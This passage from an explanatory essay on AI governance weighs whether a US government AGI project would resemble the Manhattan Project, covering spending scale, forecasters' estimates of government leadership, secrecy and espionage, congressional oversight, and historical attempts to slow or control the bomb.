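A government project would therefore add much less money, relative to existing spending, than the Manhattan Project did. In the three years after August 1942, the US programme spent more than a hundred times as much as it had before. A hundred times what the four companies plan to spend in 2026 would be $72.5 trillion, more than twice the annual output of the US economy.

A government could still add things that companies cannot easily buy. It could pool the companies' chips, put its own orders ahead of other customers' and require stricter security. It could also keep funding the work if investors lost confidence. That could matter because Epoch AI projected in June 2026 that capital spending by five large technology companies would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of that year.

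### How often the government has led

*The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* describes a 2025 workshop that estimated how likely a government project is. The organisers listed 35 American innovations, including the atomic bomb. They counted a project as government-led if the government decided when to start and stop it and acquired the result.

| Type of innovation | Share led by the government |
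|---|---|
| Projects costing over 0.1 percent of GDP | 78% |
| Ambitious technologies in science and engineering | 63% |
| Technologies with both beneficial and harmful uses | 57% |
| Technologies used throughout the economy | 40% |
| Past advances in AI | 23% |

AI could belong to any of these groups, so the answer depends heavily on which one seems most relevant. The 78 percent is probably the least useful, because few companies in the past could spend 0.1 percent of GDP. In 2026 the four technology companies planned to spend an average of 0.6 percent of GDP each. The list of ambitious technologies comes from Davidson and leaves out the ones that failed, so it can show who led the successes but not whether government leadership made success more likely.

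Six professional forecasters and five experts on US AI policy then estimated the chance that a government-led project would build the first AI system able to speed up AI research tenfold. They were to assume that someone in the United States would build one by 2035. Their answers averaged 34 percent and ranged from 11 to 61 percent. A simple statistical model that gave the five groups equal weight produced 59 percent.

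The participants gave lower estimates than the model. Several thought that the government would prefer to support private companies, or that such a system might arrive before the government had organised a project. They considered a consortium of several laboratories the most likely form, at 14 percent, and gave nationalisation only 4 percent. Their estimates hardly changed after discussion.

### Rivals, secrecy and changes of purpose

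Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that an American race for superintelligence would provoke China, which might sabotage the project before it succeeded, and that a huge data centre would be hard to hide. The workshop's organisers worried that even confident predictions of a US project could lead other countries to start their own.

The Manhattan Project did not provoke Germany, because Germany did not know about it. Wellerstein points out that nobody publicly called for an atomic bomb programme, and that the project's security staff would have silenced anyone who had. A project that Congress debates and funds in public cannot surprise anyone in the same way.

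Advocates reply that China will race whatever the United States does. Aschenbrenner expects it to launch a formidable effort of its own, and Clayton thinks that coming second would increase the risks. They may be right, but the Manhattan Project's leaders were just as worried about Germany, long after it had decided against building a bomb.

The Manhattan Project also weakens the argument that a government can keep AGI secret. Soviet spies obtained details of the bomb despite military security. Wellerstein concludes that the secrecy hid the project from Congress and the public but not from Stalin. A government might protect an AI system better than a startup can and still fail to keep it from a determined rival.

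Secrecy caused other problems. When members of Congress tried to investigate the project, officials turned them away, and Representative Albert Engel threatened to raise the project on the House floor. The purpose of the bomb also changed with little debate. It began as a deterrent against Germany, but the United States used it against Japan, which had no bomb. Officials did not set up a committee on postwar questions until May 1945. Wellerstein would support another such project only against a threat as grave as a Nazi bomb had seemed.

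Aschenbrenner agrees that the government should not hide an AGI project from Congress, and suggests that the Senate confirm its leaders. He slightly exaggerates the wartime secrecy when he says that even the vice president did not know about the bomb project. Truman did not know as vice president, but his predecessor, Henry Wallace, had known since 1941. Senate confirmation would make the leaders more accountable, but it would not necessarily stop the project's purpose from changing. Aschenbrenner wants to use superintelligence for defence first, which was also the original purpose of the bomb project.

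*An AI Manhattan Project is not inevitable* questions whether AGI is enough like a bomb to need a government project. If thousands of companies build AGI into different products, the government can keep its military uses secret without controlling the whole industry. Most military technologies work this way. Aschenbrenner expects AGI to reach that stage eventually, as aircraft did when Boeing used its experience with bombers to build airliners, but only after a dangerous early period under government control.

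### Calls to slow down

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He called for independent evaluators inside AI companies, for companies to coordinate the pace of progress, and for international cooperation. Trump has resisted tighter regulation, arguing that a slowdown could help Chinese companies.

Atomic scientists' attempts to control the bomb are only a partial parallel to Amodei's position. In 1945 a group in Chicago tried to start a discussion about the shift from deterring Germany to using the bomb on Japan, but the people in power never took their proposals seriously. The group raised the issue when the bomb was almost ready, and secrecy prevented them from appealing to the public. Amodei can argue in public while AI is still developing, and he runs a company that could slow its own work, though it might lose ground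 to competitors.

International control of the bomb also had a practical advantage, because only large plants could make fissile material and inspectors could have looked for them. The Soviet Union still rejected the terms the United States proposed in 1946. Inspectors could look for large data centres in a similar way, but anyone who steals the file of a trained model can copy it.

Szilard's attempt in 1939 to stop physicists from publishing on fission is closer to a voluntary agreement among AI companies. It required a few competing laboratories to withhold their results without a government forcing them to, and it collapsed within weeks, once the Paris group published. But Szilard wanted to slow down only Germany, and to speed up the work in New York.
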